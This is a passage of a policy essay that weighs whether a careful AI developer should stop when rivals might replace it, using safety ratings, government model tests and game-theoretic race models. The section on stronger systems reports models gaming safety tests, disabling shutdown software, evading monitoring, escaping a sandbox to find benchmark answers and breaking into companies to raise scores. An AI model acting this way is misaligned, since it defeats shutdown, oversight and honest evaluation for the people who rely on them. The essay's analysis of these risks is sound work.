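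Real developers' judgments are not independent, because they read the same research and use similar tests. If all five relied on one flawed test with a 10% chance of passing an unsafe system, the chance that anybody went ahead would be only 10%, but all five would then go ahead. Developers also stand to make money by proceeding, which biases them all toward going ahead. If this raised each one's independent chance of error to 20%, the chance that at least one would wrongly go ahead would be 67%.

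### How much developers differ

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the latest broad comparison of AI companies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in July, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. The existential safety grade measures how well a company has prepared for systems that match or exceed human abilities. The current harms grade mostly measures how safely its existing models behave in tests.

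| Developer | Country | Overall grade | Overall score | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D− | F |
| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 | C− | F |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | D− | F |
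| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores is wide, but the companies that could replace Anthropic fastest scored close to it. OpenAI, which matched Anthropic's best model within about a week in November, scored only 0.38 points lower on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. The gap would be much larger if the United States halted its industry and a Chinese company became the successor. Nationality is still a poor guide to the grades, since xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies, and both of those scored higher than Meta on current harms.

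A company's ranking can also change quickly. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A developer deciding whether to stop has to guess how careful its successor will be when it finishes the system, and today's grade may be out of date by then.

The index relies mainly on public documents, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. The four companies that didn't answer its survey, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, also scored lowest. Part of the gap in scores may therefore reflect how much each company publishes.

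The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in July. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but refused none of ten tasks that involved building a software attack step by step. The model also answered sensitive questions about biology more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

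GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the system will read. None of the publicly known attacks worked on it. It withstood CAISI's custom attacks longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American models. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable than leading American models.

All these results make an open-weight model look safer than it is, because anyone who downloads it can remove its refusals. CAISI therefore treats its findings as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. A company that keeps its weights private can check each request and cut off users, and this control over access may be the largest practical difference between the leading American developers and their likely Chinese successors. The difference comes from publishing weights, so an American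 company that published its own would also lose this control.

In the British and American tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. The main protection was its limited skill, and that kind of protection disappears as a model improves. NIST reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, on any of the Chrome benchmark's 41 tasks, while the best models did so on an average of 20.

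### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. This unusual precaution is sensible for an open-weight model, because a user can remove its refusals much more easily than add knowledge it never acquired.

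The cuts had a modest effect. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without them solved 90.5% of tasks and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. DeepSeek reports that its open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. This is the replacement problem on a small scale, since an attacker who wanted the missing skill could download a model that is better at it from a competitor.

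The released model remained dangerous. In the AISI tests where it matched Claude Mythos 5, it refused no task, and the testers did not have to trick or modify it. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that it completed an attack on a small network in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Mythos 5, and that each successful attack cost about $42. No human defenders protected these networks, so the tests are weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-defended companies.

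Moonshot's decision still counts against the assumption that a successor will take no precautions. The Chinese company gave up some capability to reduce misuse while competing with a domestic rival that scored higher. But a large misuse risk remained, and the decision was not meant to address the other three flaws.

### What these tests miss about stronger systems

A tester can observe only what a system can do now. In the table of *x* and *y*, an objective that omits a value improves people's lives under a weak optimiser but harms them under a strong one. Watching the weaker versions more closely would not reveal the problem, because they do not yet cause the harm.

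Models are also getting better at recognising tests. The research group Neo Research found that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). During one test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better during the test than afterwards. A good result therefore proves less as models get stronger, whether the developer is careful or careless.

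AI systems from both China and the United States have escaped their developers' controls. A Chinese AI safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, but could still disable software intended to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Constantin reports that in August, Kimi K3 escaped from a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The month before, OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies to raise their test scores. OpenAI's incident was more serious even though it is the more careful of the two developers, but it was also running more capable agents.

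These incidents were recoverable because people could still stop the systems and repair the damage. They do not show which developer, if any, could control a system better than its operators at finding software weaknesses. The closest measure of this in the ratings is the existential safety grade, and the best mark is D+. The panel called the companies' efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate".

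### If everyone shares the same flaw

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it would hardly matter who built a superintelligent system with current methods. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, and many different internal goals can produce the same good behaviour. The book compares this with human evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, though people later invented sweeteners that supply none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI system to pursue goals just as far from what its training rewarded, and they expect that people would not survive its use of the world's resources for those goals.

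They add that developers would get only one real attempt. Engineers can practise on systems too weak to take over, but they must then rely on what they learned when they switch on one that could. If their methods fail then, they will have no chance to correct the mistake. This applies to a conscientious company as much as to a reckless one.

People who think care makes a large difference reply that developers can begin before they have solved the whole problem. They can use each generation of systems to study the next, give a new system little power at first, monitor it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on revising the objective gives this approach some theoretical support. But the result requires that the system change the world slowly and never prevent people from correcting it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system to violate both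 conditions.

A simple model separates the two positions. Let *s* be the probability that a shared flaw causes a catastrophe no matter who builds the system. Otherwise, a careful developer's system causes a catastrophe with probability *c* and a careless developer's with probability *d*. The careful developer's total risk is *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*, which is (1 − *s*)(*d* − *c*) lower than the careless developer's. The table uses invented values of 5% for *c* and 40% for *d*.

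| Chance of a shared flaw (*s*) | Risk with the careful builder | Risk with the careless builder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 40% | 35 points |
| 50% | 52.5% | 70% | 17.5 points |
| 90% | 90.5% | 94% | 3.5 points |

When a shared flaw is very likely, making progress on it reduces risk more than choosing the builder does. Lowering *s* from 90% to 80% would cut the careful builder's risk by 9.5 points, almost three times the reduction from replacing the careless builder with the careful one. A person who believes *s* is high therefore has little reason to build in a careless rival's place and a strong reason to want more time for research. When *s* is 50%, the choice of builder still matters a great deal, but even the careful builder's system is more likely than not to cause a catastrophe. These figures are for a single system, and the total risk from several depends on further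 assumptions.

In the ratings and tests, developers differ widely in how they guard against misuse, especially between those that control access to their models and those that publish the weights. They differ much less in readiness to control a far stronger system, because nobody has demonstrated a way to do it. The case for building before a worse developer does is therefore better supported if the main fear is misuse by hackers and terrorists than if it is losing control of the system.

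### When the rival's values are the harm

Many people who argue for staying ahead of China worry instead that a Chinese system would work exactly as the Chinese government intended. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police officers and officials who could refuse an order or leak a secret. A state with obedient AI systems in those jobs would not need such people, and its citizens might never be able to remove their government. If that is the danger, better engineering by the successor makes the outcome worse.

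This is the second of the four flaws in its most serious form, since the objective favours a government that nobody can vote out. American institutions have begun to treat a milder version as a security problem. In a November report, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked well, and which then took years and billions of dollars to remove. It also warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, argues that testers can measure a model's ideological alignment with a foreign adversary and should include it in safety standards. It concludes that no Chinese model would come close to meeting such a standard.

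CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese, at rates similar to the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The censorship therefore mostly affects people who use the model in Chinese. It is evidence that the Chinese state shapes these products, but only weak evidence of how the state would use a far more powerful system. The state's conduct towards its own citizens is a better guide to that.

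An authoritarian government can impose its values through an AI system only if the system obeys it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the Chinese government would lose control of a superintelligent system just as an American company would, and its values would have no influence on the result. So someone who wants the United States to win the race because of the Chinese government's values is assuming either that China can solve the control problem or that the decisive systems will be weak enough for a government to control without solving it.

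An American developer, like a Chinese one, might build a system that served its owners or its government at the expense of others. The panel behind the AI Safety Index criticised the American companies that had dropped their bans on military uses of their models. American courts, newspapers and elections give Americans some protection against such a system, which is a good reason for them to prefer a domestic builder. These institutions do much less for a citizen of Brazil or Indonesia, who can't vote in American elections and would live with a foreign builder's system whether it was American or Chinese.

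## When does stopping alone lower the total risk?

A developer that stops removes the risk from its own system, but may make a rival's system more likely. The total risk falls if the first effect is larger than the second. The two are easiest to compare when the rival's plans do not depend on the developer's decision.

### When the rival does not react

Let *a* be the probability that the careful developer's system causes a catastrophe, and *b* the probability that the successor system causes one. Let *q* be the probability that somebody builds the successor system if the careful developer abstains. Let *k* be the probability that somebody still builds it, and nothing holds it in check, if the careful developer builds first.

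If the developer abstains, the total risk is *qb*. If it builds, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *kb*), which is one minus the chance that both systems turn out harmless. The table uses invented values of 10% for *a*, 20% for *b* and 90% for *q*.

| *k* | Risk if the developer builds | Risk if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 14.5% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 26.2% | 18% |

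Arguments for building usually rely on the top row and its unstated premise that the careful system replaces the careless one. With these values, building lowers the total risk only if *k* is below 44%, so building first must cut the chance of an unchecked successor by about half.

In general, stopping lowers the total risk when *a* is greater than (*q* − *k*)*b*/(1 − *kb*). The difference *q* − *k* measures how much building first displaces the successor. If building first doesn't displace the successor at all, *k* equals *q*, and stopping lowers the risk no matter how careful the developer is.

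Today's systems do little to displace rival systems. For example, the release of Claude Fable 5.2 did not keep OpenAI from releasing an equally capable model about a week later. A leading model might still help defenders repair software before attackers have a comparable model, which would lower *k* for misuse. It is harder to see how a leading model would stop a rival from losing control of its own system.

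The author's reply to a reader of *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* considers the case where the first superintelligent system does not block later ones. Above some level of risk, each side would then rather stop even if the other carries on, because joining the race would add a second danger to the one the rival is already creating.

Small changes in the inputs can change which option is safer. If replacement is 98% likely, as in the earlier illustration with six possible successors, abstaining carries a risk of 19.6%. Building is then slightly safer at *k* = 0.5.

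The answer also depends on what people count as a catastrophe. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. The American government estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds the system, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it abstains. They assume that a Chinese system would either escape control or put the United States at China's mercy, and that the American government considers these equally bad. That makes *b* 100%, so abstaining carries a 20% risk, compared with 10% for building, and the United States builds. For someone who counts only loss of control and thinks China is as likely as the United States to lose it, *b* is 10%, so abstaining carries a 2% risk, compared with 10% for building.

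### What a delay is worth

So far *b* has been fixed, but a successor that arrives later may be safer because researchers have had more time. Suppose safety research halves the successor's risk every two years, starting from 20%, and *q* is still 90%.

| Delay | Risk from the successor's system | Total risk if the developer abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| 4 months | 17.8% | 16.0% |
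| 14 months | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| 25 months | 9.7% | 8.7% |

Abstaining becomes safer than building, even at *k* = 0, once the delay exceeds about 20 months. In November 2026, a single leading company could have delayed advanced AI by about a week, which would barely lower the risk in this example. An American halt might delay it by two years, which would lower the risk a great deal. Both conclusions depend on the invented rate of safety progress, and on somebody doing the safety research and the successor using it. A successor that hurries to exploit the gap could be less safe than it would have been without the delay.

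The case for stopping also grows stronger as a shared flaw becomes more likely. Take the earlier example, in which a careful system otherwise has a 5% risk and a careless one 40%, and assume that building first completely displaces the successor. If a shared flaw is 50% likely, building carries a risk of 52.5% and abstaining 63%. If it is 90% likely, building carries a risk of 90.5% and abstaining 84.6%. Abstaining is safer when the likelihood is above about 76%, because the 10% chance that nobody builds then lowers the risk more than the extra care does. If replacement were certain, building would still be slightly safer even at 90%.

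### Racing to the precipice

Real developers watch each other and adjust. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the first well-known model of how competition affects the care developers take, and later models build on it.

Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

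Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. It also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if it wins. Each of *n* equal teams wins 1/*n* of the time, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), provided that this is below 1, and the risk of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five.

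In this model, a team that leaves the race makes it safer. The risk falls from 80% to 75% if one of five teams leaves, and from 67% to 50% if one of three does. Each remaining team is more likely to win, so it has more to lose from cutting corners. But the teams all have the same attitude to risk, so the model doesn't cover the case where the most careful team leaves.

A team's departure can raise the risk even when all the teams are equally careful. If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is more likely to win when there are fewer competitors. With *µ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk rises from 1.6% to 3% when one of three teams leaves.

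Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities increases the danger. With two teams, *µ* at 2 and *e* at 1, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if both know both. A leader that can see a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead. However, the teams choose only once, so neither can use the information to respond to the other's restraint.

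In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though each expects to lose by reaching AGI. They also find that spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk. If a company closes and its staff and investors move to its rivals, fewer firms share the same pool, so the race could become safer, provided the remaining firms are as careful as the one that closed.

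### The race as a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman consider how states would react to one another. They provisionally accept two premises held by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to have it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want to survive. They argue that these premises imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

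An AI project that gave one state a decisive advantage would have to overcome its rival's nuclear deterrent. A rival that saw such a project coming would therefore have a strong reason to steal its results, sabotage it or attack its data centres before it finished. The racing state could avoid this if its rival did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. It could try to keep the project secret, but the project's size would make that hard. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, but that implies a race so close that neither state has time for safety.

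A decisive advantage also requires a very sudden jump in capability, since a gradual one would let other states catch up. A sudden jump leaves little time to develop new ways to control the system. If the United States did keep control of it, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather nobody built superintelligence. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is a more than one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. In the assurance game at the start, where joint restraint earned only 3 points, the chance had to exceed one half.

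This is a strong argument for trying to reach an agreement, but it gives less support to stopping alone, since racing is still the best response to a rival that will certainly race. In the example about China, the United States builds as long as it thinks a Chinese system is more than 10% likely. Stopping alone helps in a trust dilemma only if it persuades the rival to stop too. Katzke and Futerman suggest conditional commitments to do this, but they call a public promise relatively weak because a state that breaks it loses only credibility.

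The argument also requires governments to act on the dangers they acknowledge. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that the United States and China are speeding up investment while acknowledging that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. He explains this with a preemption game, in which each side moves early for fear that the other will move first.

### How bad must a catastrophe be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put numbers on the condition under which a state would pause even though its rival races. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and four quantities determine what is best for them:

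- The capability gap Δ is the leader's advantage over the follower.
- The winner's advantage *W* runs from 0, where losing the race safely is as good as winning it, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is measured against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1.
- Technological uncertainty *σ* captures how unclear it is what building superintelligence would take. When *σ* is high, a lead or a sprint does less to decide who wins.

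Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on a similar scale. The surveys covered the dangers of advanced AI in general and did not compare racing with pausing, so 15% is a reasonable guess at a risk nobody has measured.

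"Pausing" here is also closer to slow development with complete safety than to stopping, because a state that pauses can still win. If two states are equally capable, *σ* is 0.1 and only one pauses, the pausing state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%.

On these assumptions, a lone pause always lowers the total risk. If both states race, the risk is 15%. If one pauses, the other wins 82% of the time, and the risk falls to 12.3%. The reduction comes entirely from the cases where the paused state wins with a safe system. If pausing meant giving up development entirely, the racing state would always win and the risk would still be 15%.

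A self-interested state may keep racing even though pausing would lower the risk. Suppose *W* is 1, so a safe victory by the rival is worth 0. If both race, each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15*C*, or 0.425 − 0.15*C*. If one pauses while its rival races, its expected payoff is 0.182 − 0.123*C*. It gives up more than half of its chance of a safe win for a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Pausing is better only when *C* exceeds 8.9, which means a catastrophe must be almost nine times as bad as a safe victory is good.

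The general threshold is *C* = *sW*(e^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1. Here *s*, the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, is 0.85, and *P* is the state's chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. The term *B* is (1 − *s*)/*σ*, which measures how much racing helps against a paused rival. The table sets *W* to 1 and uses this formula and the corresponding one for a rival that pauses.

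| State | *σ* | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to its rival | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal to its rival | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with a 73% chance | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Follower with a 27% chance | 0.1 | 2.8 | 13.4 |

A leader is more willing to stop racing than a follower, because it can slow down and still have a good chance of winning. More uncertainty also makes pausing easier, because speeding up is less likely to decide who wins.

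Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "worlds" by the outcomes that are stable in them:

| World | Stable outcome | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the rival's victory more than a catastrophe |
| Trust | Both race or both pause | Each does best by matching the other |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Each fears a catastrophe enough to pause, whatever the rival does |
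| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader is likely to win anyway, and the follower sees a chance to overtake |

For two equal states with *σ* at 0.1, Preemption applies when *C* is below 1.6, Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when it is above 8.9. One side pauses alone in equilibrium only in Subversion, which requires a substantial lead. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning on equal terms, it pauses and the follower races when *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6. The follower then wins 38% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is 5.7%, compared with 15% if both race. A leader can therefore have a selfish reason to pause alone, but only if its lead is large enough to survive the pause.

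Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of *C* are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These are signs of growing concern, but they don't show whether any government thinks a catastrophe would be twice or nine times as bad as victory would be good.

### Racing and pacing

States in that model choose once, but a real developer can slow down, see what happens and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) at every moment and can see each other's progress.

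Safety knowledge also advances, at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is danger only when the capability of the more advanced firm, the leader, exceeds the level safety has reached. A disaster can then occur at a rate *λ* and permanently end both firms' profits. This rate may grow as the leader moves further ahead of safety. If the leader pauses while it is above the safety level, the danger continues until safety catches up. Fudenberg and Koh use "pacing" to mean advancing at speed *g*, in step with safety.

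A firm's profit is e^(*αA* − *βA*′), where *A* is its own capability and *A*′ is its rival's. The firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate *β*. Since *α* is greater than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose the firms start level, exactly at the safety line, and the disaster rate beyond it is constant. If both race forever, their profits grow at *α* − *β* and the disaster rate adds to the discount rate, so racing is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)) to each firm per unit of current profit. If both pace, profits grow more slowly, at *g*(*α* − *β*), but there is no disaster, so pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)). Pacing is at least as good when

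*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The left side is the danger that pacing avoids, and the right side is the growth that both firms give up. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the cutoff for *λ* is 0.5. At a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.40, while racing is worth 0.45 if *λ* is 0.2, 0.40 if it is 0.5 and 0.34 if it is 0.9.

This condition compares two things that both firms do together. A higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*, applies to a leader whose rival will never slow down. The rival's progress costs the leader *β* whatever it does, so by pacing the leader gives up only its own growth, (1 − *g*)*α*. With the same numbers, this cutoff is 1. The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

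| Disaster rate | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both race |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Both race, or both pace |
| Above 1 | Both pace |

When the disaster rate rises with distance from the safety line, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value as the rising rate does. The table covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the safety level.

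These cutoffs are very high risks. If the unit of time is a year, a rate of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster within a year, and a rate of 1 means 63%. The cutoffs are high because a racing firm's own progress multiplies its profits more than sevenfold each year in this example, so slowing down is expensive. If safety advances at 90% of racing speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, or annual chances of about 10% and 18%. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, because the firms give up less profit by waiting for it.

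### Why a leader may wait for its rival

A leader can sometimes gain lasting safety by slowing down and letting its rival catch up. In the model, only development at the frontier creates danger, so the follower can race to catch up without adding any risk. Once the two are level, neither has a lead to protect, and both can keep to a slower pace from then on.

Whether slowing down first works depends on what the follower does after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in the middle region, where the leader is at the safety line and 0.1 units ahead. If the leader races immediately, its prospects are worth 0.345 per unit of current profit. If it paces until the follower catches up, the value falls to 0.340 if the follower keeps racing, while Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives 0.370 if the follower also paces. Compared with racing immediately, that is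 a loss of about 1.5% in the first case and a gain of about 7% in the second.

In the middle region, a firm cannot achieve the better outcome just by slowing down. Above the higher cutoff, a leader at the safety line gains by pacing at least briefly, even against a rival that always races, because the danger it avoids outweighs the loss from its shrinking lead.

Firms find it harder to stop the longer they have raced. When safety is far behind the frontier, a pause means a long wait during which the danger continues, so firms may prefer to race on. With a constant disaster rate of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two firms level with each other would wait for safety only if it could catch up within about six weeks. With a discount rate of 1.1, they would wait up to five months.

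Fudenberg and Koh also ask what a firm can guarantee itself by pausing alone, whatever its rival does in equilibrium, when strategies can depend on the whole history of the race. When two firms are level at the safety line, each can guarantee itself at least the value of racing. If one pauses, its rival is alone at the frontier and would lose its own profits in a disaster, so the rival has a reason to wait for safety before going further. Waiting also protects the firm that paused, which can therefore count on more than the value of racing. The same reasoning then applies one step earlier, when the other firm could pause, starting from this higher guarantee. Repeating the argument raises the guarantee towards a limit.

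The guarantee caps the probability of disaster by any given date if the firms start level, safety advances at more than half of racing speed, and *r* is greater than *α*. The protection is partial because a rival that gains enough from progress will still accept some danger. If the danger is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future steeply enough, both race in every equilibrium, and one firm's restraint cannot change that.

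### Hidden progress

AI companies often have internal models that are ahead of the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that a firm's progress becomes visible to its rival only after a lag *L*, when the firm deploys its model. A firm that has agreed to pace can then race in secret for a period *L* and build up a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). When the rival finds out, it may start racing too, but it cannot undo the lead.

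The firms cannot sustain joint pacing at any lag if the disaster rate is below the lower cutoff, and they can sustain it at every lag if the rate is above the higher one. Between the cutoffs, there is a longest lag at which they can sustain it, provided that the disaster rate never rises above the higher cutoff. With the numbers used above and a constant disaster rate of 0.9, that lag is about seven months. At a disaster rate of 0.6, it is about one month, because the firms have less to fear from racing. These figures assume a discount rate of 3 a year. Lowering the discount rate to 1.5 lengthens the seven-month lag to seventeen months.

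This is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found about information. In their model, a team that learns its rival is close behind can only respond by taking more risk. Here, a firm that sees its rival pacing can keep pacing, and one that sees its rival racing can respond in time. Openness helps when developers can change course, so the gap between internal and released models matters a great deal for any developer that hopes others will match its restraint.

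### Stopping first and waiting to be followed

In *Racing to Ruin*, published two months earlier, the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assume that stopping is permanent and that danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so once both firms stop, they can safely enjoy what they have already built.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, there is a level of technology beyond which neither will go. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival, now alone, will no longer find further progress worth the risk. If a firm stops earlier, its rival carries on at least as far as a monopolist would. So even when the rival is observant and rational, a developer can achieve only so much by stopping alone, because the rival still wants a better system after the competition has ended.

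Delay and distrust make it harder to go first. Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms. Each would be better off stopping immediately if the other did too, but either may face a rival that never stops. In their numerical example, the disaster rate is 1, the discount rate is 0.1, *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.25. Per unit of current profit, racing forever is worth 1.2, stopping alone forever is worth 0.7, and stopping immediately together is worth 10 to each firm.

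Suppose the rival takes one unit of time, on average, to notice that the other firm has stopped. Stopping first is then worth 4.7 against a rival that will follow, and it is better than racing forever if the chance of having such a rival exceeds 11%. If the rival notices at once, the threshold falls to 5%. These thresholds are low because, at a disaster rate of 1, a race that never ends will almost certainly destroy both firms within a few units of time, so even a small chance of ending it is valuable.

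Faster news can also do harm, because it tempts each firm to wait until the other has stopped. Suppose a firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than 2.3 units of time on average, two rational firms can both stop on a date they expect. If it takes less than 0.6, stopping first is worthwhile. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3, both race until disaster strikes. Partial transparency can therefore be worse than either more or less transparency.

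### Where the conclusions depend on the assumptions

In all the race models with formulas above, only the winner's system or the frontier creates a risk for everyone. A careless system that arrives later adds no risk, which amounts to setting *k* at zero. Dropping this assumption makes racing alongside a rival more dangerous, which strengthens the case for stopping. But it also gives a leader less reason to wait while a careless rival catches up. Roussel and colleagues list the possibility of a later system among their model's limitations.

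Most of these models also assume that developers who behave the same way pose the same risk. Fudenberg and Koh's disaster rate depends on how far the frontier is ahead of safety, not on who is at the frontier. The comparison of *a* and *b* does let risk differ between builders, but it leaves out how they react to each other. None of these models can therefore settle whether a careful leader should slow down and let a careless follower draw level. If the follower's system would be much more dangerous at the same capability, the benefit of pacing together could disappear.

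Another assumption in the models is that the players agree about the danger. A rival that thinks the disaster rate is below the lower cutoff will not match a careful firm's pause, whatever the careful firm believes. The pause then has the same effect on the total risk as it would if the rival did not react at all. Evidence that raises the rival's estimate may lower the total risk more than the pause itself.

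In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research progresses at the same speed, *g*, whatever the firms do. But a company that pauses in the way Irving describes would move its researchers to safety work, which could raise *g*. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.3 and 0.6. At a disaster rate of 0.9, pacing would be stable and joint racing no longer would be. However, many safety researchers study the most advanced AI models. If a pause left them without newer ones and *g* fell to 0.3, the cutoffs would rise to 0.7 and 1.4. Whether a pause speeds up safety research is therefore one of the most important questions for a developer considering stopping alone, but these formal models assume the answer.

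The firms in these models also count a disaster only as lost profit. A developer that cares about everyone else's losses would accept restraint at a lower level of risk. Its rivals would too if law or public pressure made them bear more of those losses.

Two players are also too few to represent an industry in which at least seven companies are close to the frontier. A firm whose only rival stops may slow down, but if one of seven firms stops, the remaining six are still racing each other. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make pausing rational in fewer situations.

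*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a larger population in which developers copy whoever is doing well. Ignoring safety makes a developer faster by a factor *s* but risks a setback. When the prize is close, everyone would be better off if all were safe once the probability of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, but safe conduct spreads by imitation only above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, safe developers lose to faster ones, and others copy the winners. In the main version, the setback strikes only the careless developer, so the model describes ordinary product failures better than a catastrophe for everyone, although Han and colleagues report the same pattern when others share the harm.

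Which developer stops also matters. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, modelled the same race on networks in which a few developers have many connections and most have few. Unsafe development was much less common than in a population where everyone is equally connected. They suggest that changing the behaviour of a small, well-connected minority could move the whole population towards safety. Restraint by a company that many others compete with and imitate might therefore lower the total risk more than restraint by a company with few competitors or imitators.

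## Should a careful developer take the lead and pause later?

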